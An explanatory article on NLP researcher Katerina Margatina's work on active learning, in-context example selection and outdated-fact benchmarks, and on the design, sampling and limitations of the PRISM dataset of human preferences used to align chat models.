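# Katerina Margatina and the PRISM dataset of human preferences

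## Katerina Margatina's career and the ideas behind the research

Katerina Margatina is a researcher in natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems that handle human language. Much of her work concerns the labels and ratings that people produce for language models, and how to get the most out of a small number of them. She also co-authored, with eleven others, the paper on PRISM, a dataset of human preferences. The paper won a best paper award in 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

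PRISM matters to AI alignment because developers train chat models on datasets of human judgements, which often contain little about the people who made those judgements. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as steering AI behaviour towards a set of preferences or values, which leaves open whose preferences should count. PRISM records how 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated their own conversations with 21 language models, and it links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

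### Education and posts

Margatina studied electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens from 2012 to 2019. A CV she wrote during her doctorate lists a final thesis there on transfer learning (reusing what a model has learned on one task to help with another) and third place among 30 participants in a 2018 competition on detecting emotion in text. From November 2018 to July 2019 she worked as a machine learning engineer at DeepSea Technologies, a start-up in Piraeus.

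In October 2019 she began a PhD at the University of Sheffield under Nikos Aletras, funded by an Amazon Alexa Fellowship. From June 2021 to February 2022 she visited the University of Copenhagen, where she worked with Anders Søgaard on learning from disagreement and on cultural differences in language technology. With Søgaard and twelve others, she co-wrote *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), which argues that what speakers write and what they need from software vary with culture as well as language. Her later work on PRISM addressed a similar concern.

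Margatina then interned at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in New York from April to August 2022, where she worked on testing whether language models contain outdated facts. From August 2022 to March 2023, she interned at Meta's AI research laboratory in London, where she studied how to choose the examples that go into a model's prompt. In the same years, she won research grants with Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale, who later co-authored PRISM. Her doctoral thesis, dated July 2024, brings together four papers on active learning.

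The PRISM paper lists Margatina at AWS AI Labs but notes that she worked on the dataset at Sheffield. A year later, *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models call the right software functions during a conversation, and the best model scored only about 40%. Her latest affiliation on record is AWS Agentic AI Labs, listed without a job title in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026). That paper tries to get AI agents to work together by having each one rate its partners' warmth and competence. The front page of her personal website still describes her as a final-year doctoral student.

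### Active learning

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The usual method is supervised learning, in which people label some of the reviews and a model learns from them. Reviews are plentiful, but labelling costs money, especially for tasks that need experts. The model also learns far more from some labels than from others, and very little from the thousandth review that calls a film "wonderful".

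Active learning is a procedure in which the model helps choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. The version that Margatina (2024), in *Exploring Active Learning Algorithms for Data Efficient Language Models*, studies starts from a pool, which is the collection of unlabelled examples available for selection. It then runs in a loop:

1. People label a small batch from the pool. Researchers usually pick this first batch at random, because no trained model exists yet to guide the choice.
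2. The researchers train a model on the labelled examples.
3. The model makes a prediction for every example left in the pool, and a rule called the acquisition function scores the examples and picks the next batch.
4. People label that batch, which moves from the pool into the training set.
5. The researchers train the model again on the larger set and return to the third step. They stop when the money for labels runs out or the model is accurate enough.

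One experiment in the thesis used a pool of 22,500 film reviews. It added 1% of the pool, or 225 reviews, in each round, up to a limit of 15%, or about 3,400 labels.

The baseline is random sampling, which selects the examples for people to label by chance. An acquisition function is worth using only if a model trained on the examples it selects does better than one trained on the same number of random examples. Active learning aims to come close to the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool, fully labeled, while labeling only a fraction of it.

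#### Uncertainty sampling

The most familiar acquisition functions choose the examples about which the current model is least sure. This is uncertainty sampling. A classifier does not only output a label, it assigns a probability to each possible label, and those probabilities show how close the decision was. A common measure of the closeness is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label, and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. With two labels the maximum is 1. For three invented reviews the calculation comes out like this:

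| Review | Probability positive | Probability negative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A masterpiece from start to finish" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| "Decent, if a little slow" | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| "I laughed, though probably not where I should have" | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

If the budget allows one more label, uncertainty sampling picks the third review for the annotator to label. The model's prediction for that review is close to a guess, so it can learn the most from that label.

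A simpler rule picks the example whose most probable label has the lowest probability. This rule and entropy always agree when there are two labels, but they can differ when there are more. For example, a classifier that sorts news into four topics might give one article probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0, and another 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The simpler rule picks the first article because its top probability is lower. Entropy picks the second, by 1.71 to 1.00, because the model gives every topic some probability. Other acquisition functions pick examples on which several trained models disagree, or examples estimated to cause the largest change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

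All of these rules depend on a model that is still poor in the early rounds, when it has been trained on only a few hundred labels, and its probabilities may be a bad guide to what it has not learned. As Margatina notes, examples that are hard for a classifier tend to be hard for people too, so annotators may take longer to label a batch of uncertain examples than a random batch of the same size.

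#### Diversity sampling

Another problem with uncertainty sampling is that it scores each example on its own. If the model finds sarcasm difficult, the 200 top-ranked examples may all be sarcastic reviews from which it would learn the same thing. Diversity sampling instead chooses examples that differ from one another, so that they cover the pool. One way to do this is to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, group similar texts into clusters, and take the example nearest the centre of each cluster. However, some clusters will contain easy examples that the model already classifies correctly, and labelling those is largely wasted effort.

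Many methods therefore combine the two aims. One is contrastive active learning, which Margatina and colleagues introduced in 2021. The thesis concludes from the wider literature that no acquisition function consistently beats the others.

#### Why researchers simulate it

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated active learning. The researchers take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and treat the texts as the pool. When the acquisition function selects an example, the program reveals its label instead of asking an annotator for one.

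Researchers simulate active learning mainly because labelling is expensive. The examples selected vary with the acquisition function and the random start, so labels bought for one run are of limited use in the next. One study in the thesis compared random sampling with four other acquisition functions on five datasets and repeated the runs five times, which would have required more than a hundred separate labelling projects with live annotators. Simulation also provides an upper benchmark, the score of a model trained on the whole pool, because the pool is already labelled. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) accept that academic groups can hardly work any other way, but criticise how simulation affects the results.

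### Pretrained models, fine-tuning and prompts

The models in these experiments are pretrained, and most are masked language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. During pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words around them. For example, it learns that "long" is more likely than "blue" to fill the gap in "the film was so ___ that I left early". The hidden words are the correct answers, so this stage needs no human labels.

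Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a particular task. For film reviews, the researchers add a small layer that outputs "positive" or "negative", then adjust the weights on the labelled reviews. In Margatina's active learning experiments, fine-tuning starts again from the pretrained weights in every round.

In-context learning adapts a large language model to a task without changing its weights. The user puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt, followed by the new case, and the model continues the pattern. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) treat the choice of demonstrations as a single round of active learning, in which the user picks a handful of examples from a pool, labels them, and puts them in the prompt.

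### How human feedback trains a chat model

Active learning, as described so far, selects which examples annotators should label and assumes that each has a correct label any competent person would give. This is mostly true for the topic of a news article, but much less true for the judgements that shape chat models.

A pretrained model continues text, so it makes a poor assistant by itself. Developers usually fine-tune it on sample conversations, then use human feedback, meaning people's ratings or comparisons of its responses. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three stages.

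In the first, the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Choosing the better response is much quicker than writing a good one, so developers can collect many of these comparisons.

In the second stage the developers train a reward model. This is a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, *r*, as an estimate of how much people would like the response. The usual way to connect that number to the recorded choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

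P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit people's choices.

In the third stage, the chat model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person needs to look at these responses, so a limited set of comparisons can steer a very large amount of training. The developers also subtract a penalty from the score. This penalty, whose strength is usually written β, grows as the chat model moves away from its starting point. Without it, the chat model tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates. Some other methods skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons, but they need the same kind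 of data.

#### Why it matters who gives the feedback

The reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who is asking. When people disagree, the score reflects the balance of opinion among those the developers recruited, and the third stage can exaggerate that balance considerably.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to a question about immigration and 40% prefer response B. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points. In theory, the best solution to the third stage multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the two responses were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1. When the chat model gives one of these two responses, it gives A about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B. If the developers had recruited a group that preferred B by 60% to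 40%, the model would give B just as often.

Real training never reaches this ideal solution, and a larger β would weaken the effect. But a modest majority among the raters can still lead a model to give every user nearly the same answer.

How much the choice of raters matters depends on the question. Kirk and colleagues contrast asking for the capital of France with asking whether abortion is wrong. Almost any group of informed raters would teach the model the same thing about the first question, but the choice of raters may determine what it learns about the second.

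Kirk and colleagues find existing feedback datasets poorly suited to the second kind of question. Many draw on small or biased samples from narrow crowdworking or technology communities, and many record only which of two responses a person chose, not how strongly they preferred it. When a dataset holds little or no information about its raters, nobody can tell whether a model's leaning reflects wide agreement or the views of the particular people the developers hired.

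## Research on active learning and outdated models, 2021 to 2023

### Contrastive active learning

Uncertainty sampling can fill a batch with near-duplicates, and diversity sampling selects easy examples. Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples*, proposed an acquisition function meant to avoid both problems. Contrastive active learning, or CAL, selects texts that the model represents similarly to texts it has trained on, but to which it assigns very different class probabilities. Such pairs probably lie close to the model's boundary between two classes, where a new label should help most.

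After each round of training, CAL scores every example in the pool in three steps:

1. It finds the ten labelled examples nearest to the candidate, using the lists of numbers with which BERT represents each text.
2. It measures how far the model's prediction for each of these neighbours diverges from its prediction for the candidate.
3. It averages the ten results.

The candidates with the highest averages go to the annotators. The measure in the second step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how much one probability distribution differs from another:

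KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

Here P is the prediction for the labelled neighbour, Q is the prediction for the candidate, and the sum runs over the possible labels. The result is zero when the two predictions match. Suppose a neighbour has the prediction (0.8, 0.2), meaning 80% for the first class and 20% for the second. Three similar candidates would score as follows:

| Candidate's prediction | Calculation | KL divergence |
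|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) | 0.03 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) | 0.09 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) | 0.33 |

The model is equally uncertain about the candidates at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so entropy does not distinguish them. CAL ranks the one at (0.4, 0.6) higher, which the model puts in the opposite class from its neighbour.

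Margatina and her co-authors tested CAL in simulations on seven datasets, covering sentiment, topics, paraphrases and whether a passage answers a question. It performed clearly better than the other methods on three topic datasets (DBpedia, PubMed and AG News) and slightly better than entropy on three others. On the seventh, the film-review dataset SST-2, most methods performed alike. They acknowledge that no acquisition function consistently won by a large margin. CAL took about 25 minutes on average to select a batch, compared with under 7 for entropy.

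Results on data from a different source were mixed. Models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, reached 79.0% accuracy with CAL and 76.3% with random sampling. When models were trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, entropy scored highest, at 85.5% to CAL's 85.0%, but the differences were within the variation between runs. On paraphrases, CAL led random sampling by 0.3 points.

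The texts that CAL selected were almost as uncertain as those that entropy selected, and less varied than a random sample in the model's own representation. CAL is therefore closer to a refined form of uncertainty sampling than to an even mix of uncertainty and diversity. Margatina and colleagues attribute its better results than entropy to its selection of texts that are more typical of the pool. However, their printed formula for typicality gives higher scores to texts farther from their neighbours, which makes the explanation doubtful.

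### Training the model better

In *On the Importance of Effectively Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Active Learning* (2021), Margatina, Barrault and Aletras kept ordinary uncertainty sampling but changed how they trained the model. Before any labelling, they continued BERT's pretraining on every text in the pool to adapt the model to the kind of text it would later classify.

They also lengthened fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually makes three passes over the labelled examples, which is often too few with only a hundred examples. They allowed up to 20 passes and kept the version of the model that did best on a separate validation set. They also capped the warm-up, the opening phase in which training takes smaller steps, because a warm-up set as a share of 20 passes would be far too long for a large dataset.

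The gains over standard fine-tuning of BERT were largest at the start. With labels for 2% of the pool, accuracy was 45 points higher on TREC-6 (a small set of questions sorted into six types), 30 points higher on DBpedia and 12 points higher on IMDB. Both versions selected examples by entropy, so the selection rule cannot explain the difference. The various acquisition functions produced similar results. Margatina and colleagues concluded that the training method can matter more than the choice of examples.

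The benefit of the two changes varied by dataset. On AG News, which has 114,000 texts in its pool, longer fine-tuning made no difference and only the extra pretraining helped. On TREC-6, the model overfitted during the extra pretraining, learning the quirks of a small set of texts. When trained on all the TREC-6 labels, the model with extra pretraining scored 77.2% on the test set, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary model.

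### Tests by other researchers

Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, asked how often someone who adopts a published method for a new task would beat random sampling. In 1,050 trials, they compared CAL and three other active learning methods with random sampling on five datasets, varying the batch size and the prediction pipeline (the combination of text representation and classifier).

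They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of texts in the class that the model finds). CAL scored below random sampling in 55.6% of comparisons and lowered F1 by about 1% on average. Whether active learning helped depended more on the pipeline than on the selection rule, which fits the conclusion of the adaptation paper.

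The 55.6% figure needs context because six of the seven pipelines put a simple classifier on top of fixed text representations, whereas Margatina and her co-authors designed CAL for a model that they fine-tuned in every round. With the one fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the four active methods together fell below random sampling in only 7.7% of comparisons, though the average gain was only about 1%. Ghose and Nguyen also reproduced CAL's published result on AG News under the original conditions, so their criticism is about how well the method works in other settings.

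They also criticise the original experiments for relying on large validation sets whose labels did not count towards the budget. The adaptation paper has the same weakness. On TREC-6, the 45-point gain appeared with about 100 labelled training questions, but the validation set held another 546. A team that could label only 100 questions would have no such set for deciding when to stop training.

Rare classes ought to suit active learning, because random sampling finds few examples of them. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested CAL and seven other active methods on classes that made up about 1% of the texts. Each run started from 100 labelled texts and added 1,000 more. In some runs, the starting examples of the rare class all came from one subgroup, as they might if someone had found them by keyword search. On AG News, these examples included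 world news but no sport, and on a hate speech dataset they included attacks on Muslims but none on other religious groups.

| Test | Random sampling | CAL |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, unbiased start, F1 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| AG News, biased start, F1 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| AG News, recall on the omitted subgroup | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Hate speech, unbiased start, F1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Hate speech, biased start, F1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
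| Hate speech, recall on the omitted subgroups | 0.17 | 0.14 |

CAL did far better than random sampling on news but no better on hate speech. The small gap in recall on the omitted religions is within the noise, but after the biased start CAL also found only 20% of the attacks on Muslims, while random sampling found 49%. Silcock and Löwe suggest that CAL did worse on hate speech because the task is harder. CAL depends on the classifier's predictions, and the classifier separated news topics well but was wrong about most of the comments it flagged as hate speech. Discriminative active learning, which ignores the predictions and picks texts unlike those already labelled, found 55% of the attacks on the omitted groups. Silcock and Löwe's explanation is tentative because it rests on only two datasets.

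### Does simulation give the right answer?

All these results come from simulated active learning, which uses existing labels instead of asking annotators for new ones. Margatina and Aletras (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that the stakes are higher in active learning than in most machine learning research, because a team can retrain a bad model but cannot recover money spent on labelling the wrong examples. The team also runs active learning only once, so it cannot compare several methods and keep the best.

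Simulation may understate the value of active learning. Researchers often clean a dataset before publishing it and remove examples on which annotators disagreed. The remaining texts may be so alike that any random subset trains a model nearly as well as a carefully chosen one. Other datasets contain wrong labels, repeated texts and nonsensical examples. Uncertainty sampling tends to select these because they are difficult for the model, whereas a real annotation team could discard them. Margatina and Aletras cite an experiment by Snijders and colleagues in which uncertainty-based methods did poorly on a language task at first, but beat random sampling after the researchers removed such outliers from the pool.

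Simulations may also overstate how well active learning works. Researchers usually start with a balanced set of labelled examples, which they can arrange only because they already know the labels. Their datasets also tend to come from a fixed period, while the texts that a real system receives keep changing. Finally, examples selected and labelled for one model may be less useful for training its successor. Lowell and colleagues had earlier found that one type of neural network could learn less from examples selected by a different type than from random ones.

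Margatina and Aletras are inclined to think that simulation understates how well active learning works, because uniform pools and unremoved outliers would explain why so many methods perform alike and fail to beat random sampling. This explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out that the methods are simply weak. They call it a conjecture and ask groups with enough money to test it. Some of the rare-class experiments removed one artificial advantage by using starting examples that did not represent the whole class, although they kept equal numbers from the two classes. The results still depended on the task.

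Margatina and Aletras also suggest that active learning could make training on human feedback more data-efficient and more robust, but they ran no experiment on this. A developer might ask people to compare only the pairs of responses that would most improve the reward model. The model's uncertainty would be harder to interpret than in topic classification, because it may simply reflect disagreement among people about which response is better.

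### Choosing examples for a prompt

With large language models, the number of labels can fall from thousands to a handful, which makes the choice of each one more important. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from the GPT and OPT families on 24 tasks, 15 of them classification and 9 multiple choice. The models had between 124 million and 30 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations, chosen in one of four ways:

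- **Random:** 16 examples picked by chance.
- **Diversity:** one example from each of 16 clusters.
- **Uncertainty:** the 16 texts with the highest perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the words of a text.
- **Similarity:** the 16 examples closest in meaning to the test item.

Similar demonstrations worked best, by a wide margin in classification and a narrower one in multiple choice. Diverse ones usually came second, and uncertain ones did worst. On average, the smallest GPT-2 model with similar demonstrations classified better than GPT-NeoX, which is about 160 times larger, with random ones. As a check, the researchers filled the prompts with the least similar examples, and performance dropped sharply.

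Similarity selection needs 16 labelled neighbours for each test question, so 1,000 questions could require up to 16,000 labels, or somewhat fewer where the neighbours overlap. Random, diversity and uncertainty selection need only 16 labels in total, because the same demonstrations serve for every question. The user cannot skip the labelling, since random labels on the similar examples made performance much worse on most of the datasets tested. Similarity selection therefore suits someone who already has a large labelled collection, while the diversity result is more relevant to choosing which 16 examples to label.

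The ranking also depended on the measure. Similarity performed best on F1, but diversity performed best on accuracy in a comparison that used three models. The poor result for uncertainty does not fully reverse the earlier findings, because the earlier experiments measured uncertainty about the label, while perplexity depends on the wording of the text and ignores the label. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, also began to benefit from uncertain examples, which Margatina and colleagues take as a hint that larger models might behave differently.

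In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) later looked for a better signal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, but did not find one. For each dataset, they paired about 1,000 candidate demonstrations with every test item and summarised the activations by their average, spread and similar statistics. The correlation between these summaries and how much each demonstration helped never exceeded 0.33 in either direction, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none.

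Osman and colleagues used only one demonstration per prompt and models with 3 or 8 billion weights. They averaged each demonstration's score over all the test questions, so they were looking for demonstrations that help across the test set. They did not test whether activations could be used to match a demonstration to a particular question.

### Testing whether a model is out of date

The facts a model has learned will go out of date, however well a team chooses its training examples. Margatina, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a test for this problem in *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift*. Temporal concept drift is change over time in facts or language that makes a trained model out of date. Their test covers changes in facts.

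The test questions come from Wikidata, a public database that records when many of its facts were true. The researchers chose 16 kinds of fact, such as who plays for a team or who heads a government, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for each kind. They then built a separate test set for every quarter from spring 2019 to spring 2022, averaging about 8,500 questions each. They compared each quarter with the one before and sorted the facts into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. Unchanged facts test whether a model retains old knowledge, while updated and new ones test whether it has picked up recent changes. The software can generate new test sets for later periods.

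They tested 11 versions of RoBERTa that another group had trained on successively more recent Twitter posts, and questioned them in three ways:

1. **Filling one gap.** The model predicts a single token, which is a word or part of a word. This excludes about 95% of the questions, because most answers are longer. It can also mark a model wrong when it knows the fact: asked for the surname of the British prime minister, one version answered "Boris".
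2. **Generating a longer answer.** The model fills between one and five gaps from left to right.
3. **Scoring the right answer.** The program hides one token at a time and measures how much probability the model gives to the correct one. Lower scores are better.

With one gap, all 11 models performed about equally. With longer answers, the newer models did better. The scoring method also favoured the newest model, as these four versions show:

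| Twitter data up to | Score on facts from spring 2019 | Score on facts from spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 34.88 | 35.31 |
| March 2020 | 24.47 | 24.42 |
| March 2021 | 25.76 | 26.02 |
| June 2022 | 21.48 | 21.39 |

Margatina and colleagues take the newest model's lead as evidence that training on recent text helps. But that model leads by as much on facts from 2019 as on those from 2022, and most of the improvement came with one extra quarter of data. The overall score therefore seems to reflect better training in general more than knowledge of recent events.

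This is because between 90% and 99% of the facts in each quarter's test set were unchanged, according to the counts in the paper's appendix (a passage in the main text swaps the figures for unchanged and updated facts). Among the questions with one-token answers, no quarter had more than three updated facts, so a test limited to those questions could hardly detect an outdated model.

Testing the updated facts separately, with longer answers, is more informative, although each quarter had only 56 to 296 of these facts. Models tended to do best on facts that had changed in the last quarter of their training data, and worse on facts that changed in the following quarter. This pattern is expected of a model going out of date, but it varied from one version to another.

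## How and why the PRISM dataset was built

### The argument for new feedback

Before PRISM, the human feedback behind well-known chat models came from very few people. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024) describes a review of 95 papers in which the Oxford researchers found that raters were usually small groups that did not necessarily represent any larger population. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the PRISM paper, gives figures for several early studies. For one Anthropic dataset, 28 people, all living in the United States, provided more than 80% of the feedback. OpenAI used 40 raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and only 19 of them answered questions about their background. Some later public datasets involved thousands of volunteers from narrow communities. OpenAssistant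 Conversations had about 13,500 contributors, and of the 270 who answered a survey, 89% were male, with a median age of 26.

When developers pool ratings from such groups, a model learns one group's preferences as if they were everyone's. In MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*, Kirk calls this the assumption of a "generic human". Kirk and Hale give the example of a user who asks for help planning a wedding and is told about a white dress and roses, a bias that OpenAI researchers reported in 2021. Kirk would prefer the model to respond with a follow-up question, since weddings differ.

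Kirk and colleagues conclude that feedback should come from more people and stay linked to whoever gave it. Recruiting more varied raters would, by itself, only change which majority's preferences the reward model reflects. Linking each rating to a person also lets researchers see which groups a model serves badly, give some groups more weight, or fit a model to an individual.

The argument leaves open whether a wider group of raters would produce a noticeably different model, an empirical question that the group examined in three case studies. But Kirk and colleagues also see participation as valuable in itself, as a matter of justice or democratic right. They are wary of replacing human raters with simulated ones partly because people would then have no say, even if a language model could imitate their ratings well enough to train another model.

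Three words in the paper's subtitle describe how PRISM tries to meet these aims. "Participatory" means that people give informed consent and are paid, unlike the billions of internet users whose writing language models already depend on, who never chose to contribute. "Representative" refers mainly to two samples, from the UK and the US, that the researchers matched to census data. Anyone averaging preferences has to decide whose to include, and a country's adults are one defensible choice. "Individualised" means that every rating carries a pseudonymous identifier linking it to a detailed profile of the participant.

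### Who did the work

Kirk, Hale and Bertie Vidgen conceived the project, and Oxford researchers led the data collection and analysis. The paper credits Margatina, its fifth author, with work on the design of the data collection and on processing the metadata.

Each of the dataset's 106,554 texts has metadata recording its language, whether it might contain personal information, and whether an automated filter from OpenAI flagged it as harmful. Software flagged 167 texts by participants as possibly containing personal details, but a manual check found none that did. The OpenAI filter flagged 634 texts, or 0.6% of the total (a passage in the appendix gives 0.06%). The researchers kept these so that others could study how models respond to harmful prompts.

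Two engineers at MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared datasets and tests for machine learning, also co-wrote the paper. They worked on the chat interface, which ran on the consortium's Dynabench platform.

### What a participant did

Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They had to be at least 18 and use a laptop or desktop computer. After a short introduction to language models, each participant filled in a survey with five parts:

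1. **Experience.** How familiar they were with language models and what they used them for. About 10% were not familiar with them at all.
2. **Instructions for an AI.** Two to five sentences on how a model should always behave. The paper compares these to a constitution. "Factual" was the most common descriptive word in them.
3. **Stated preferences.** Sliders showing how far they agreed that certain qualities, such as factuality or safety, are important in a language model.
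4. **Self-description.** A few sentences about their values and what mattered to them. Many people wrote about honesty, hard work and empathy.
5. **Demographics.** Age, gender, education, work and similar details, with ethnicity and religion in the participant's own words.

The free-text answers took more work to analyse. Participants described their ethnicity in 264 different ways. The researchers first used GPT-4 Turbo to group the answers, but it made some mistakes, such as classing "american" as white, so two of the authors checked the groupings by hand.

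The participant then moved on to the chat interface and was instructed to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. An unguided conversation could be about anything. A values conversation had to be about something important to the participant, such as work, religion or family. A controversy conversation had to be about something people in the participant's community or country would disagree on. The participant chose the type before writing an opening message. Opening messages included "Does God exist?" and a request for a quick Christmas breakfast menu.

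The program sent the message to four models picked at random from the 21 and showed their responses without naming the models. If a model failed or took longer than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer than four responses. Participants rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The program stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display the number, because people might otherwise have anchored later scores on earlier ones.

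The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. The participant then rated two of its responses to each new message. They had to send at least one more message, and the average conversation had 3.4 turns. At the end, they rated the winning opening response on seven qualities, said how much each quality had influenced their choice, and wrote feedback on the whole conversation.

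### Stated and contextual preferences

PRISM records two kinds of preference. Stated preferences are what participants said in the survey that they wanted from a language model, and contextual preferences are how they rated actual responses during conversations. Kirk and colleagues avoid the economists' term "revealed preference" for the ratings because it carries assumptions about how choices show what people want.

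In the survey, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and answers varied widely. Participants' free-text answers also conflicted directly. One person wanted a model to be sensitive to indigenous views, and another wanted it to reflect Western cultural norms. Some asked for a model that seems human, while others wanted one that does not pretend to be.

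Stated preferences correlated only weakly with the matching ratings participants gave after conversations. This could mean that people do not know what they want until they see it, or that they gave the answers they thought the researchers expected. Alternatively, a participant who cares a great deal about safety may have asked only about recipes, where safety hardly came up, or may have found none of the four responses safe. Kirk and colleagues list several such possibilities and do not choose between them, so the weak correlation is poor evidence that people misreport their preferences.

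### What the slider adds and what it costs

A slider records how strongly a person preferred one response to another and whether they thought both were bad, which a simple choice between the two does not. Researchers can also turn scores into a ranking, but not the other way around.

The difficulty comes in comparing people. Suppose two participants rate the same pair of responses:

| Participant | Response A | Response B | Preferred response | Average score |
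|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 70 | A | 72.5 |
| Second | 20 | 5 | A | 12.5 |

The second participant may simply be a harsh marker. If so, researchers should normalise the scores, which means subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores vary:

z = (score − person's average) / person's standard deviation

For both participants this gives +1 for response A and −1 for response B, so they look identical. A typical PRISM participant gave about 49 scores, so normalising would keep more detail about which responses the person liked most, but it would still remove the difference in overall level. That would be a mistake if the second participant belongs to a community that all the models serve badly, because the researchers would need to know about the low scores. They cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Raw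 and normalised scores ranked the 21 models almost identically, so the problem matters more for judging how well models serve particular people than for comparing the models.

Sliders are also imprecise. In the few cases where a participant rated the same response to the same message twice, the two scores differed by 5.8 points on average, though the median difference was 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest treating gaps smaller than 5 to 10 points as ties. Scores also cluster at exactly 50 because some participants did not move the slider. They write that it might have been wiser to have participants rank the responses, or to collect both ratings and rankings.

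### The sample

Data collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Of the 1,500 people who completed the survey, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with language models, which produced 68,371 scored responses. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the whole task took 70 minutes on average. About 61% of the conversations were of the values or controversy type. The models came from six providers and included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

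Accounts of PRISM differ on how international it is. Kirk and Hale describe people from 75 countries, while MLCommons counts 38. The PRISM alignment project website is more precise and says that participants were born in 75 countries. The lower figure is the number of countries in which they lived. (Both totals appear to count "prefer not to say" as a country, since the appendix names only 74 and 37.)

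The difference matters because the researchers had tried to exclude expatriates by inviting only people whose Prolific profile gave the same country of birth and residence. In the survey, however, 12% named two different countries, and the researchers kept them. Those people account for the extra countries. PRISM includes 19 people born in Nigeria, nine born in India and four born in China, but none who lived in those countries. More than 20 countries of birth have one participant each. Kirk and colleagues tried to spread places evenly across world regions, recruiting separately for each country where they could, but Prolific had few suitable workers in much of the world. For example, all its eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa.

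#### The UK and US samples

Prolific offered census-representative samples, matched on age, gender and ethnicity, only for the UK and the US. The researchers planned for 300 people in each country, Prolific's minimum. They ended up with 386 in the US and 341 in the UK, partly because two cyberattacks interrupted the task. When participants timed out, Prolific gave their places to other people, and many of the original participants then came back to finish.

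Neither sample matched its census exactly. The UK sample had too few people over 65. The US sample had too many white and middle-aged people, and too few in a combined group made up largely of Hispanic people. Prolific matched each trait separately, so a sample could have the right share of women and the right share of Black people but the wrong share of Black women.

Kirk and colleagues corrected for some of this by drawing smaller samples that were closer to the census, with 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. The remaining gaps are within about seven percentage points. However, a smaller sample is more likely to be unrepresentative on traits they did not match, such as income or political affiliation.

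### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to PRISM is that it covers only English-speaking online workers. About 99% of its texts are in English, and all the participants came from one website. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this in a heading that describes PRISM as still subject to the "tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker". They also accept that a study in a single language can capture only so much cultural diversity, and call for similar work in other languages.

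A related complaint is that the participants are mostly white, Western and educated. About 65% are white, 59% have a university degree and nearly half live in the US or the UK. The researchers reply that the two census samples cause part of the skew, that users of the data can remove or shrink those samples, and that PRISM is still much more diverse than early feedback datasets. This last claim holds for geography and age, but less clearly for ethnicity. Anthropic's group of 28 was 68% white, while only 32% of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered were white. Unlike those earlier datasets, PRISM has enough people from some minority groups to study them, including 122 Black and 122 Hispanic participants.

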